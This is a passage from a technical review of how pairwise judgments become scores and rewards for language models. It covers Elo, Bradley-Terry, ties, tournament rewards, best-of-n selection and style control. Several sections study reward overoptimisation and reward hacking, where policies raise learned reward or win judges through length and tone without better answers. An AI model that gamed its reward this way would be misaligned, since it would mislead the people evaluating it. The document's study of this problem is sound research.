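*Mixture models* divide judges into groups and learn a separate reward for each. Gölz and colleagues describe several, including some that train the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In Population 1, that would favour Y, which gives the two groups 0.9 and 1, over X, which gives them 1 and 0. But in practice the groups' utilities aren't known, and each group's learned reward has its own zero and scale, so the developer must decide how to compare them. Mixture models also need either group labels or several comparisons linked to each judge.

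*Personal rewards* estimate what each user wants, sometimes from only a few comparisons. If everyone in Population 1 got their favourite answer, average utility would be 1, higher than any single answer can achieve. The method requires data on each user, and it doesn't help when everyone has to share the same answer.

A single policy can also give each answer a probability that reflects the share of people who like it best, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes. Pairwise data limit these shares but don't always determine them. Everyone whose favourite is A must prefer A to every other answer, so A's share can't be larger than its lowest win rate. For X, Y and Z, the limits are 60%, 40% and 0%. Since the shares must add up to 100%, these are the exact shares. In the example with six models, F's share could be anything from 0 to 40%.

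Kim and colleagues use the set of possible shares to build a policy that gives each group some minimum representation and limits how much any group can gain by misreporting its preferences. But proportionality doesn't maximise average utility. Writing X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time gives Population 1 an average utility of 0.74, which is better than always writing X but worse than always writing Y.

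For leaderboards, Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called *local stability*. A list of the top $k$ models is stable unless more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In their first population, 40% of people prefer F to all of the top three, A, B and C. That is more than a third, so the list is unstable.

Their algorithm builds the list in rounds, each time adding models for users whom the earlier choices served badly. In a simulation based on Arena data, they ranked 20 models and treated the 20 largest prompt categories as groups of users with similar tastes. The Bradley-Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and top five when users within each group were very similar, and for the top five when they were moderately similar. Their algorithm's rankings were stable at every length.

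The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. For a list of $k$ models, at most about $16/k$ of users prefer any one outside model to every model on the list, which rules out nothing when the list has 16 or fewer models. For a full ranking, the bound is about $64/k$ at best.

The method also can't use existing votes, because it has to choose which models each user compares based on that user's earlier answers. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to $k$. The method assumes that each user has a fixed ranking of the models, but someone may prefer one model for programming and another for poetry. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating each combination of user and task as a separate type, which would require several comparisons from the same person on the same kind of task.

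## How much does the aggregation method change the scores?

Different methods can produce different rankings from the same comparisons, mainly when some items face stronger opponents than others. Suppose judges make 16 comparisons among four answers. A beats B 2–1, A beats C 6–2 and C beats D 4–1, and nobody compares the other pairs.

The table gives each answer's win rate, Elo rating and Bradley-Terry score, with the last converted to the chess scale. Every answer starts with an Elo rating of 1500, and $K=40$. In the "forward" column, Elo processes all of one pair's results before moving to the next pair, starting with A against B and ending with C against D. Each pair's final result is a win for its weaker answer. (For A and C, the order is three A wins, a C win, three more A wins and another C win.) The "reverse" column uses the same 16 results in the opposite order.

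| Answer | Win rate | Elo, forward | Elo, reverse | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 1554 | 1591 | 1686 |
| B | 33% | 1487 | 1490 | 1565 |
| C | 46% | 1508 | 1474 | 1495 |
| D | 20% | 1451 | 1445 | 1254 |

Win rate puts C above B because C was compared five times with the weakest answer, while B was compared only with the strongest. The Bradley-Terry fit compares B and C through A, their common opponent. B lost to A by 2 to 1 and C lost by 3 to 1, so B ranks higher. C's wins over D have no effect on the gap between B and C.

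That gap is only 0.41, and with so few comparisons its standard error is 1.47, so the true order could easily be reversed. With 100 times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.15, but win rate would still put C first.

Elo agrees with win rate in one order and with Bradley-Terry in the other. In the forward order, C's wins over D come last, and they earn a lot of points because D still has its starting rating of 1500. In the reverse order, C gains those points early and then loses them to A. Even if each pair met often enough for its gap to settle before the next pair began, the forward order would still leave C about 150 points above B on average.

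When every pair of items is compared equally often, win rate is the Borda count and ranks items in the same order as Bradley-Terry. Tang and colleagues prove that the two rankings also agree, given enough data, if the two sides of each match are chosen independently. In seven of their eight datasets, however, strong players tended to meet strong opponents. The correlation between opponents' scores was 0.40 in online chess and 0.37 on Chatbot Arena. Under such matching, a strong model's win rate understates its strength.

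### When the order of results carries information

Chess games happen in sequence, but comparisons of language models can all happen in parallel. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) points out that their order may reflect only how someone stored the file. The paper studies how Elo scores for language models depend on match order and on $K$, and it averages the scores over many shuffled orders. Averaging removes the effect of the stored order, but the scores still depend on $K$ and on the starting rating.

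The order of games is useful when rating players whose skill changes. Tang and colleagues computed Elo ratings from 11.6 million online chess games in their real order, then in 100 random orders. Ratings from the real order differed from the shuffled ones by more than chance would explain (p = 0.01). Players improve and meet different opponents over time, and a method that gives recent games more weight can track these changes. A stored response never changes, so there is no reason to give its latest comparison more weight than its first.

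### Scores from a random walk

*Rank Centrality* (2012) computes scores from a random walk that tends to move towards better items. At each step, the walk picks one of the current item's opponents and moves there with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the opponent won. Otherwise it stays put. If $y_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons between $i$ and $j$ that $j$ won, the chance of moving from $i$ to $j$ is

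$$P_{ij}=\frac{y_{ij}}{d},$$

where $d$ is at least the largest number of opponents any item has. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. An item therefore scores well if it beats many items or if it beats items that score well themselves.

In the example, with $d=2$, the walk moves from B to A with probability ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ and from A to B with probability ½ × ⅓ = ⅙. Moves in the two directions balance when the walk spends twice as much time at A as at B. It spends 52%, 26%, 17% and 4% of its time at the four answers, a ratio of 12:6:4:1, which is the same as the ratio of their Bradley-Terry strengths.

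The match is exact because this comparison graph has no loops. The earlier three-answer example has a loop, and there the random walk gives strengths of 3.8:1.7:1 instead of 4:2:1.

The walk uses only the proportion of wins in each pair, so it ignores how many comparisons a pair had. This helps when the preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example, where each answer beat the next 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry ranked A first because judges compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs. The random walk gives all three answers equal scores no matter how often judges compare each pair. But a pair with three comparisons has as much influence as a pair with 3,000, so noise in pairs with few comparisons distorts the scores more.

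When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, neither maximum likelihood nor the spectral method has a clear statistical advantage. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) shows this for identifying the K best items, using a regularized form of maximum likelihood. Without regularization, both methods also fail on undefeated items. In the spectral method, a random walk that reaches an undefeated answer never leaves, so every other answer gets a score of zero.

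### Comparisons with more than two outcomes

Judges can also say how much better one answer is. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, describe a family of models for such data. Let $r$ be the result of comparing $i$ with $j$, positive if $i$ is better and larger if it is much better. Its probability is

$$p(r)\;\propto\; f(r)\,e^{\,r(s_i-s_j)},$$

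where $f$ is the distribution of results between two equally good items. A user only has to choose $f$. If $r$ can be only ½ or −½, with equal chances for equal items, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If $f$ is a normal curve, fitting the scores becomes a least-squares problem, as in HodgeRank.

Fageot and colleagues prove three properties for the whole family, provided the fit includes the usual penalty on extreme scores. Exactly one set of scores fits best. An item's score rises whenever it does better in a comparison. If the results have a maximum size, there is a limit to how much one comparison, such as a misclick, can move the scores. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare videos to decide which should be recommended more, uses a model from this family.

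For stored responses or a fixed list of models, a batch Bradley-Terry fit is usually the best default, and the generalised version makes sense if judges give graded answers. Elo is preferable when items change or results arrive too fast to refit. Win rate is good enough for a small group if every item is compared with every other. The random walk is a useful check because a large disagreement with Bradley-Terry suggests that the data don't fit on one scale.

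### Elo predicts better than it ranks

Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight of their datasets, but Elo still predicted results well. They compared Elo with TrueSkill and with two methods that can represent cycles. One gives each player a list of numbers instead of a single rating, and the other records the win rate of every pair. The table shows each method's average log loss when predicting the next game. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for every game scores 0.693.

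| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | List of numbers | Pair records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Language models | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

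On Go, rating each player with a list of numbers beat plain Elo, but TrueSkill, which like Elo ranks players on a single scale, beat both. The more flexible methods did best only on the Hearthstone decks, each of which had thousands of games.

A method's loss is the loss that its best fixed scores would still have, plus its *regret*, the extra loss while it is still learning. The first part is higher for a simple model that doesn't match the data. For Elo with a suitably shrinking step size, the average regret per game is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$ for $N$ players and $T$ games, even if the results don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. A method that keeps a record of every pair has far more values to estimate, so it needs far more games before its flexibility lowers the total loss.

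However, good predictions don't guarantee a correct ranking. In simulations with randomly chosen opponents, Tang and colleagues found that methods that predicted better also ordered pairs better. But they also constructed a five-player example in which the schedule causes a serious error. The players are numbered from best to worst, and each does at least as well as the next against every opponent, but only four pairs ever meet.

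| Pair that meets | True win rate of the first player |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 99% |
| 2 and 4 | 70% |
| 4 and 5 | 51% |
| 3 and 5 | 99% |

Player 2 would win 60% of games against player 3, but they never play. With unlimited data, the fitted scores of players 1 to 5 are 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0. Player 3 is 3.71 ahead of player 2, which implies a 98% chance that player 3 would win. Player 3 gets so much credit for beating player 5 because player 5's fitted score is nearly as high as player 4's.

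The confidence intervals do not reveal the error. With 10,000 simulated games, the interval was 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3 and 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2. A test on future games from the same schedule would not reveal it either, because the fit predicts all four scheduled pairs perfectly. The error appears only when players 2 and 3 meet. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) also proves that Elo fails to recover the transitive part of some very simple games, even though those games contain no cycles.

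### Three ways to treat ties

In September 2024, Chatbot Arena's data contained 1.37 million votes on 129 models, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 ways of fitting these votes. Some drop the ties, some count each tie as half a win for each side, and others give ties their own probability.

There are two classic formulas for that probability. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. In terms of the strengths $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$,

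$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\nu\pi_j},\qquad P(j\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_j+\nu\pi_i},$$

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model instead uses

$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}.$$

In both models, a larger $\nu$ means more ties, and ties are most likely between equal items.

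Suppose X beats Y 50 times, loses 20 times and ties 30 times. The table's last column shows the factor by which the best policy would multiply X's odds over Y if these scores were rewards and the KL penalty had strength 0.5.

| Treatment of ties | Score gap | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.92 | × 6.3 |
| Half a win each | 0.62 | × 3.4 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.69 | × 4.0 |
| Davidson | 0.92 | × 6.3 |

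How ties are counted can also change the order. Suppose that, against the same reference answer, P has 10 wins, 5 losses and 85 ties, while Q has 60 wins and 40 losses. If ties are dropped, P wins 67% of the time and Q 60%, so P ranks higher. If each tie counts as half a win, P drops to 52.5% and Q ranks higher. The Davidson model gives the same order as the half-win method here if both pairs share the same $\nu$, because its fit matches each item's total of wins plus half its ties.

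On the Arena votes, the classic formulas had errors of more than 10% in predicting ties. Ameli and colleagues let $\nu$ vary between pairs of models, which reduced these errors by a factor of about 100 and also improved the predictions of wins and losses. The rankings changed much less. The top models' positions were stable across 12 representative methods, while lower-ranked models moved more. Allowing for correlations between models affected the ranking more than the treatment of ties did.

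### Ranking a group of answers during training

Some reinforcement learning systems collect new comparisons at every training step. They build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of $N$ answers to each prompt. Each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and training uses the *group-normalised advantage*

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

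Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. Suppose the true quality of the answers in a group has a standard deviation of 0.03, and the judge's scores contain random errors with the same standard deviation. Half the variance of the advantages is then noise. If the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.01, noise makes up 90% of the variance, but the division keeps the advantages as large as before.

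In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) see noisy scoring as the main obstacle to training agents on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. On one example prompt, repeated scores of the same answer varied about as much as scores of different answers. They therefore had an AI judge compare the answers in pairs, showing it each pair in both orders, and tried five tournament formats.

- In a *round robin*, every answer meets every other, and the win rate decides the ranking.
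- In *anchor-based ranking*, every answer meets a single reference answer, the one the policy writes when it always picks the most likely next word.
- In *seeded single elimination*, the anchor comparisons produce a provisional ranking, which sets the draw for a knockout. The top seed meets the bottom seed, and so on. The round an answer reaches decides its rank, and average scores separate answers that go out in the same round.
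- In *double elimination*, the draw is random and an answer goes out after two losses.
- In a *Swiss tournament*, answers with equal records meet in each of about $\log_2 N$ rounds.

A knockout among eight answers takes seven comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one answer. Seeding takes seven more. The table shows how many comparisons each format takes for eight answers and the trained policy's win rate against fixed baseline answers on 250 travel-planning requests.

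| Format | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor-based | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded single elimination is almost as accurate as a round robin with half as many comparisons. The saving grows with the size of the group, and 16 answers need 30 comparisons instead of 120. But they judge accuracy by the trained policy's win rate, which doesn't measure how closely the two formats' rankings agree. With 250 requests, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so the top three formats are hard to tell apart. Seeded single elimination beat the round robin on two of the five kinds of request, which is probably chance if the round robin ranks answers more accurately.

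Whatever the format, the ranks become rewards through

$$r_i=1-\frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1},$$

where the best answer has rank 0. Eight answers therefore get rewards of 1, 0.86, 0.71 and so on down to 0. After normalisation, their advantages are 1.53, 1.09, 0.65, 0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53.

With groups of 16, ArenaRL reached a win rate of 41.8% on travel planning, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with separate scores and 17.2% for GSPO, a related method. On research reports it reached 64.3%, compared with 25.2% for both. But ArenaRL's judge also received the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge for the other two received only the final answer, so the gains can't be credited to ranking alone. The win rates on research reports also count only valid answers, and GRPO's policy produced one on just 17 of the 100 tasks, compared with 99 for ArenaRL. The advantage was smaller on ordinary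 writing tasks, where ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6.

### Does the tournament itself help?

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, because the methods it compares share the same judge, training data and number of answers per prompt, and differ mainly in how they turn judgments into rewards. Each prompt gets eight answers, which compete in one or more knockout tournaments, each with a new random draw. An answer earns a point for every win, and the totals are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

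Repeating the knockout makes the scores depend less on the draw. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best of eight answers has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and earning nothing. The table shows scores on a benchmark of research reports after one pass through the training data.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 or more | 11 hours | 39.0 |
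| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 |
| One knockout | 7 | 60 hours | 42.4 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 63 hours | 51.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 |

After a second pass, the best of the ten tournament designs Yang and colleagues tried scored 55.1. Comparing all pairs scored 50.6, and GDPO, the best method based on separate scores, scored 50.7. But the ten designs averaged 47.1 after the first pass and 51.8 after the second, only about one point more than comparing all pairs. More knockouts didn't reliably help, and most results come from a single training run.

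Other tests give mixed support. When a different AI judge evaluated the policies from the first pass, it put all four knockout policies in the table 3 to 8 points ahead of the all-pairs policy. But it ranked the four in a different order, with the policy that used four knockouts first. On a benchmark of medical questions, the four knockout policies averaged 51.6, against 51.7 for all pairs and 48.2 to 50.6 for separate scores. Comparing answers therefore looks better than scoring them separately in most cases, but it is less clear which comparison format is best.

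If judges compare every pair, the formula also matters less, because the schedule is balanced. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, trained two models with rewards based on win rate, Elo or a method of their own that deletes comparisons until no cycles remain. On Arena-Hard, the larger model scored 51.6, 52.0 and 52.9 with these rewards, and the smaller one 51.9, 50.9 and 52.5. The reported errors were 0.8 to 1.5 points, so most of these differences could be noise. (Both models had started at about 49.)

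Judges produced cycles in 5 to 9% of groups of four answers, so the deletion method had nothing to delete in most groups. When three answers do beat one another in a circle, the choice of which comparison to delete is arbitrary. Win rate correctly gives the three answers equal scores, while the deletion method puts one first and another last.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps ArenaRL's seeded knockout and rank rewards but also asks the judge to identify the steps that decided each contest. Those steps get up to twice the normal advantage if the answer ranked in the top half. The judge also writes down successful strategies, and the system stores them and adds the most useful ones to later prompts.

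| Method | Judge calls per training step | Travel planning | Research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, separate scores | 128 | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Pref-GRPO, win rate over all pairs | 960 | 32.2% | 47.3% |
| ArenaRL | 240 | 35.9% | 54.7% |
| ArenaFlow | 248 | 55.4% | 69.1% |

The judge calls are for travel planning. ArenaRL scores lower here than in its own paper because this version skipped the initial training on example solutions. Pref-GRPO's judge again saw only final answers, so ArenaRL's lead over it doesn't show that knockouts beat comparing all pairs. ArenaFlow uses the same ranking method as ArenaRL, so its advantage comes from the extra feedback. Its travel planning result fell to 41.2% without the stored strategies and to 48.6% without the extra credit for decisive steps.

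### What rank-based rewards discard

Suppose the policy's eight answers to one prompt are worth 90 to 97 points out of 100, and its eight answers to another prompt are worth 10 to 17. Both groups get the same rewards, from 1 down to 0. The answer worth 90 gets an advantage of −1.53 and the answer worth 17 gets +1.53, so training makes the better answer less likely and the worse one more likely.

This is reasonable within each prompt, since better answers gain at the expense of worse ones. It also removes the arbitrary offsets between prompts. Ordinary GRPO does the same when it subtracts the group's mean, even if the judge scored each answer separately.

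Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between answers. If one answer is worth 95 and the other seven are worth about 10, normalised scores give the good answer an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. With ranks, the good answer gets only 1.53, and the seven bad ones range from 1.09 to −1.53, depending on tiny differences or the judge's mistakes. A group of eight equally good answers gets the same spread, although there is nothing to learn from it.

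ArenaRL's rewards average one half in every group, so the average can't show whether the policy is improving. Tournament-GRPO's rewards also measure each answer only against the others in its group. Yang and colleagues therefore judge progress by testing the policy on a separate benchmark, not by the reward curve. They also add one point to the reward of every answer in the required format. The point helps only when some answers in a group have the right format and others don't. If all eight answers get the format wrong, the advantages are the same as if all eight had got it right.

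If a stored answer of known quality were entered in every tournament for its prompt, its falling rank could show that the policy was improving. ArenaRL's anchor can't show this because the policy writes a new one each time, so the anchor improves along with the other answers.

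## When does a score mislead about an individual response?

On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-100/400}}=64\%$$

of their contests, ignoring ties. The lower-rated model still wins the other 36%. Even with a 400-point lead, the favourite loses 9% of the time.

A higher-rated model loses some contests because voters make mistakes, and others because the lower-rated model gave the better answer. Suppose the higher-rated model wins 80% of contests on three-fifths of prompts and 40% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 64%, but the lower-rated model is the better choice on the remaining two-fifths of prompts. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an analysis of Chatbot Arena votes from 2024, gives a real example: Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked sixth overall but second on hard prompts.

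A reward model avoids this problem by scoring the response itself, but its scores are also averages. If the network represents two responses similarly, it gives them nearly the same score, even if one contains a wrong digit that ruins the calculation.

### The better of two bad answers

If two answers both give the wrong date for a treaty, the clearer one will probably win, and the training data will look the same as if a correct answer had beaten a wrong one. A high score therefore doesn't show that an answer is good enough to use. A positive score doesn't either, because the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

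Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give judges a third choice, to reject both answers. They fix the score of rejection at zero, so that a response's score becomes

$$R(x,y)=\log\frac{P(\text{judge chooses }y)}{P(\text{judge rejects everything})}.$$

A positive score now means that a judge would rather accept the response than reject it. The standard for acceptance can differ between prompts, since people may tolerate small errors in a story but not in a factual answer.

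The zero point between acceptable and unacceptable answers is still unreliable when a system picks the highest-scoring of many answers. Suppose every answer to a hard prompt is unacceptable, but the reward model mistakenly gives 5% of them a positive score. If the system samples 32 answers, there is a 1 − 0.95³² = 81% chance that at least one has a positive score, in which case the system picks the one with the highest score.

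Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model that wrote continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier defined true quality, and a positive continuation counted as acceptable. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the chosen continuation improved, but the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model approved rose from 104 to 210.

The proposed remedy is a threshold that rises with the number of candidates. In the example, keeping the false-approval rate at 5% with 32 answers requires a threshold that only 0.16% of bad answers pass. In the experiment, the system generated 16 candidates and stopped if the best one passed. Otherwise, it generated 16 more and applied a higher threshold. False approvals fell from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1.

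The simulated judges in this experiment made only random errors in judging true quality. Real judges may accept an invented citation because they don't check it, and a positive score would then mean only that the answer looks acceptable.

Another approach is to calibrate a judge against answers already known to be right or wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this with about a hundred labels. Training a model on the resulting probabilities raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.65 points, as much as training with the answer key. But the calibration failed on problems that the model usually got wrong, which are the problems where the best available answer is most likely to be bad.

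### Why the top score is usually too high

Choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, called *best-of-n* selection, favours both good answers and answers whose scores are too high.

Suppose a response's score is $S=Q+E$, where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is the reward model's error. Both are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, so $S$ has variance 2. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. The best of 16 scores therefore averages

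$$1.77\times\sqrt2=2.50.$$

Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The highest-scoring answer has an expected quality of 1.25 and an expected error of 1.25, even though the errors average zero over all 16 answers.

If the variances differ, the share of the score due to quality changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for averages of zero is

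$$\mathbb E[Q\mid S]=S\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

| Number of answers | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Average quality of the truly best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of about 100 answers gives the same quality as choosing the truly best of 16. Selecting by score is even less effective when the answers are close in quality. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5 and the errors stay the same, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 1.97 but an average quality of only 0.39.

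### When more selection makes answers worse

In this example, the score overstates the winner's quality, but that quality still rises as the number of answers grows. The quality would fall only if the errors followed a different pattern.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows two ways a score can mislead, using a small model with a fixed list of possible outputs. In the first, the reward model overrates some rare, bad outputs. As best-of-n sampling draws more outputs, average quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 because larger samples almost always contain the most overrated output. In the second, the most overrated output is common, and quality falls from the start.

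A rare scoring flaw can go unnoticed until many answers are sampled. If a flaw guarantees the top score to one answer in 1,000, best-of-16 sampling picks such an answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-4,096 picks one 98% of the time.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the general case. Let $\bar q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at percentile $u$ of the scores for a prompt. The average quality of the best of $n$ is then

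$$V(n)=\int_0^1 \bar q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The weight $nu^{n-1}$ concentrates on the highest percentiles as $n$ grows. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that choosing from more answers can reduce quality only if $\bar q$ falls somewhere as the score rises.

How strongly a high score indicates quality depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose a response scores 6. The error must be 5 if its quality is 1, and 6 if its quality is 0. With standard normal errors, an error of 5 is about 245 times as likely as an error of 6, so the high score is strong evidence of quality. With a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom), an error of 5 is only about twice as likely, and the ratio gets closer to 1 as scores rise.

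| Errors in the scores | Average quality as $n$ grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (somewhat heavier tails) | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to that of a random answer |
| Normal, but larger for bad answers | Can fall below that of a random answer |

These results assume that quality has upper and lower limits, and the first three rows also assume that the errors don't depend on quality. The last row may be the most relevant to language models, because answers can be bad in many unusual ways.

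On real data, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with answers that a program could check, using 32 candidates per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was better than average. The six exceptions were all in programming. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 8 to 17 points worse than choosing one at random. Harmful selection was rare but severe in this test, which had too few candidates to rule out flaws that appear only in larger searches.

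### Overoptimisation in training

Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores, but by changing the policy. *Overoptimisation* occurs when further increases in the learned reward lower the true quality.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. Human labels for so many answers would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model defined true quality and labelled the comparisons for smaller reward models. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward closely followed

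$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The researchers fitted the first formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, then checked its predictions with samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

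More recent work measures how much comparison data can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model with $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the largest achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

The reason is similar to the best-of-16 calculation. The best of $m$ normally distributed answers is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above average, and $M$ comparisons can identify the best of only a limited number of answers. A policy that moves much further than $K\approx\log M$ relies on differences the data can't support.

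A test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The formula explained 95 to 99% of the variation in peak quality across a range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape is uncertain, but returns diminish rapidly under both formulas. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

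Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a policy's gain in reward reflected better answers. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies with reward models built on Qwen and Llama, and treated the average of two stronger reward models as the true quality, with all scores in standard deviations. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. The same measure gives 29% for the simple example with normal errors, so ordinary selection error may account for part of this. Quality mostly levelled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak.

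Other training runs do show a decline. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer. On a medical test unlike the training data, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training measure rose to 72%. On a science test, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. A rising reward curve therefore doesn't show that individual answers are improving.

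### Controlling for style

If judges favour long or heavily formatted answers, a model can gain points without being more accurate. In 2024 LMSYS tried to separate the two by adding style to the Bradley-Terry regression:

$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=s_i-s_j+\gamma^\top z.$$

Here $z$ contains the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and $\gamma$ contains a weight for each difference. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total for that feature and then put on a common scale. Because of the division, an extra 20 words count for more between short answers than between long ones.

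Length had a weight of 0.249, and the other three features had weights of 0.019 to 0.031. If two models have equal scores, an answer longer by one standard deviation should win 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 43 rating points.

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

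Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and tone as controls. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same win rate as a 100-point lead. Controlling for these features lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's. According to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the Llama entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and Meta should have made this clearer.

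The main objection is that style can be part of quality. LMSYS acknowledges that explaining the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. The regression can't distinguish such an explanation from padding. Because every model has its own score, the weight on length depends mainly on how often a model wins when its answer is longer than usual compared with its opponent's. If those longer answers win because they contain a correct derivation, the regression attributes the wins to length and lowers the score of a model that routinely shows its working.

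Tone raises the same difficulty. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them, which made the tone part of the task. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for loading time on its leaderboard, which is an easier case because loading time isn't part of the answer.

A style-controlled score estimates how a model would do if both answers in a comparison had the same length and formatting. This helps rank models, but it doesn't correct the score of a single answer, because the regression gives length and formatting the same weight whether the answer is padded or thorough.

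### Do benchmarks predict useful results?

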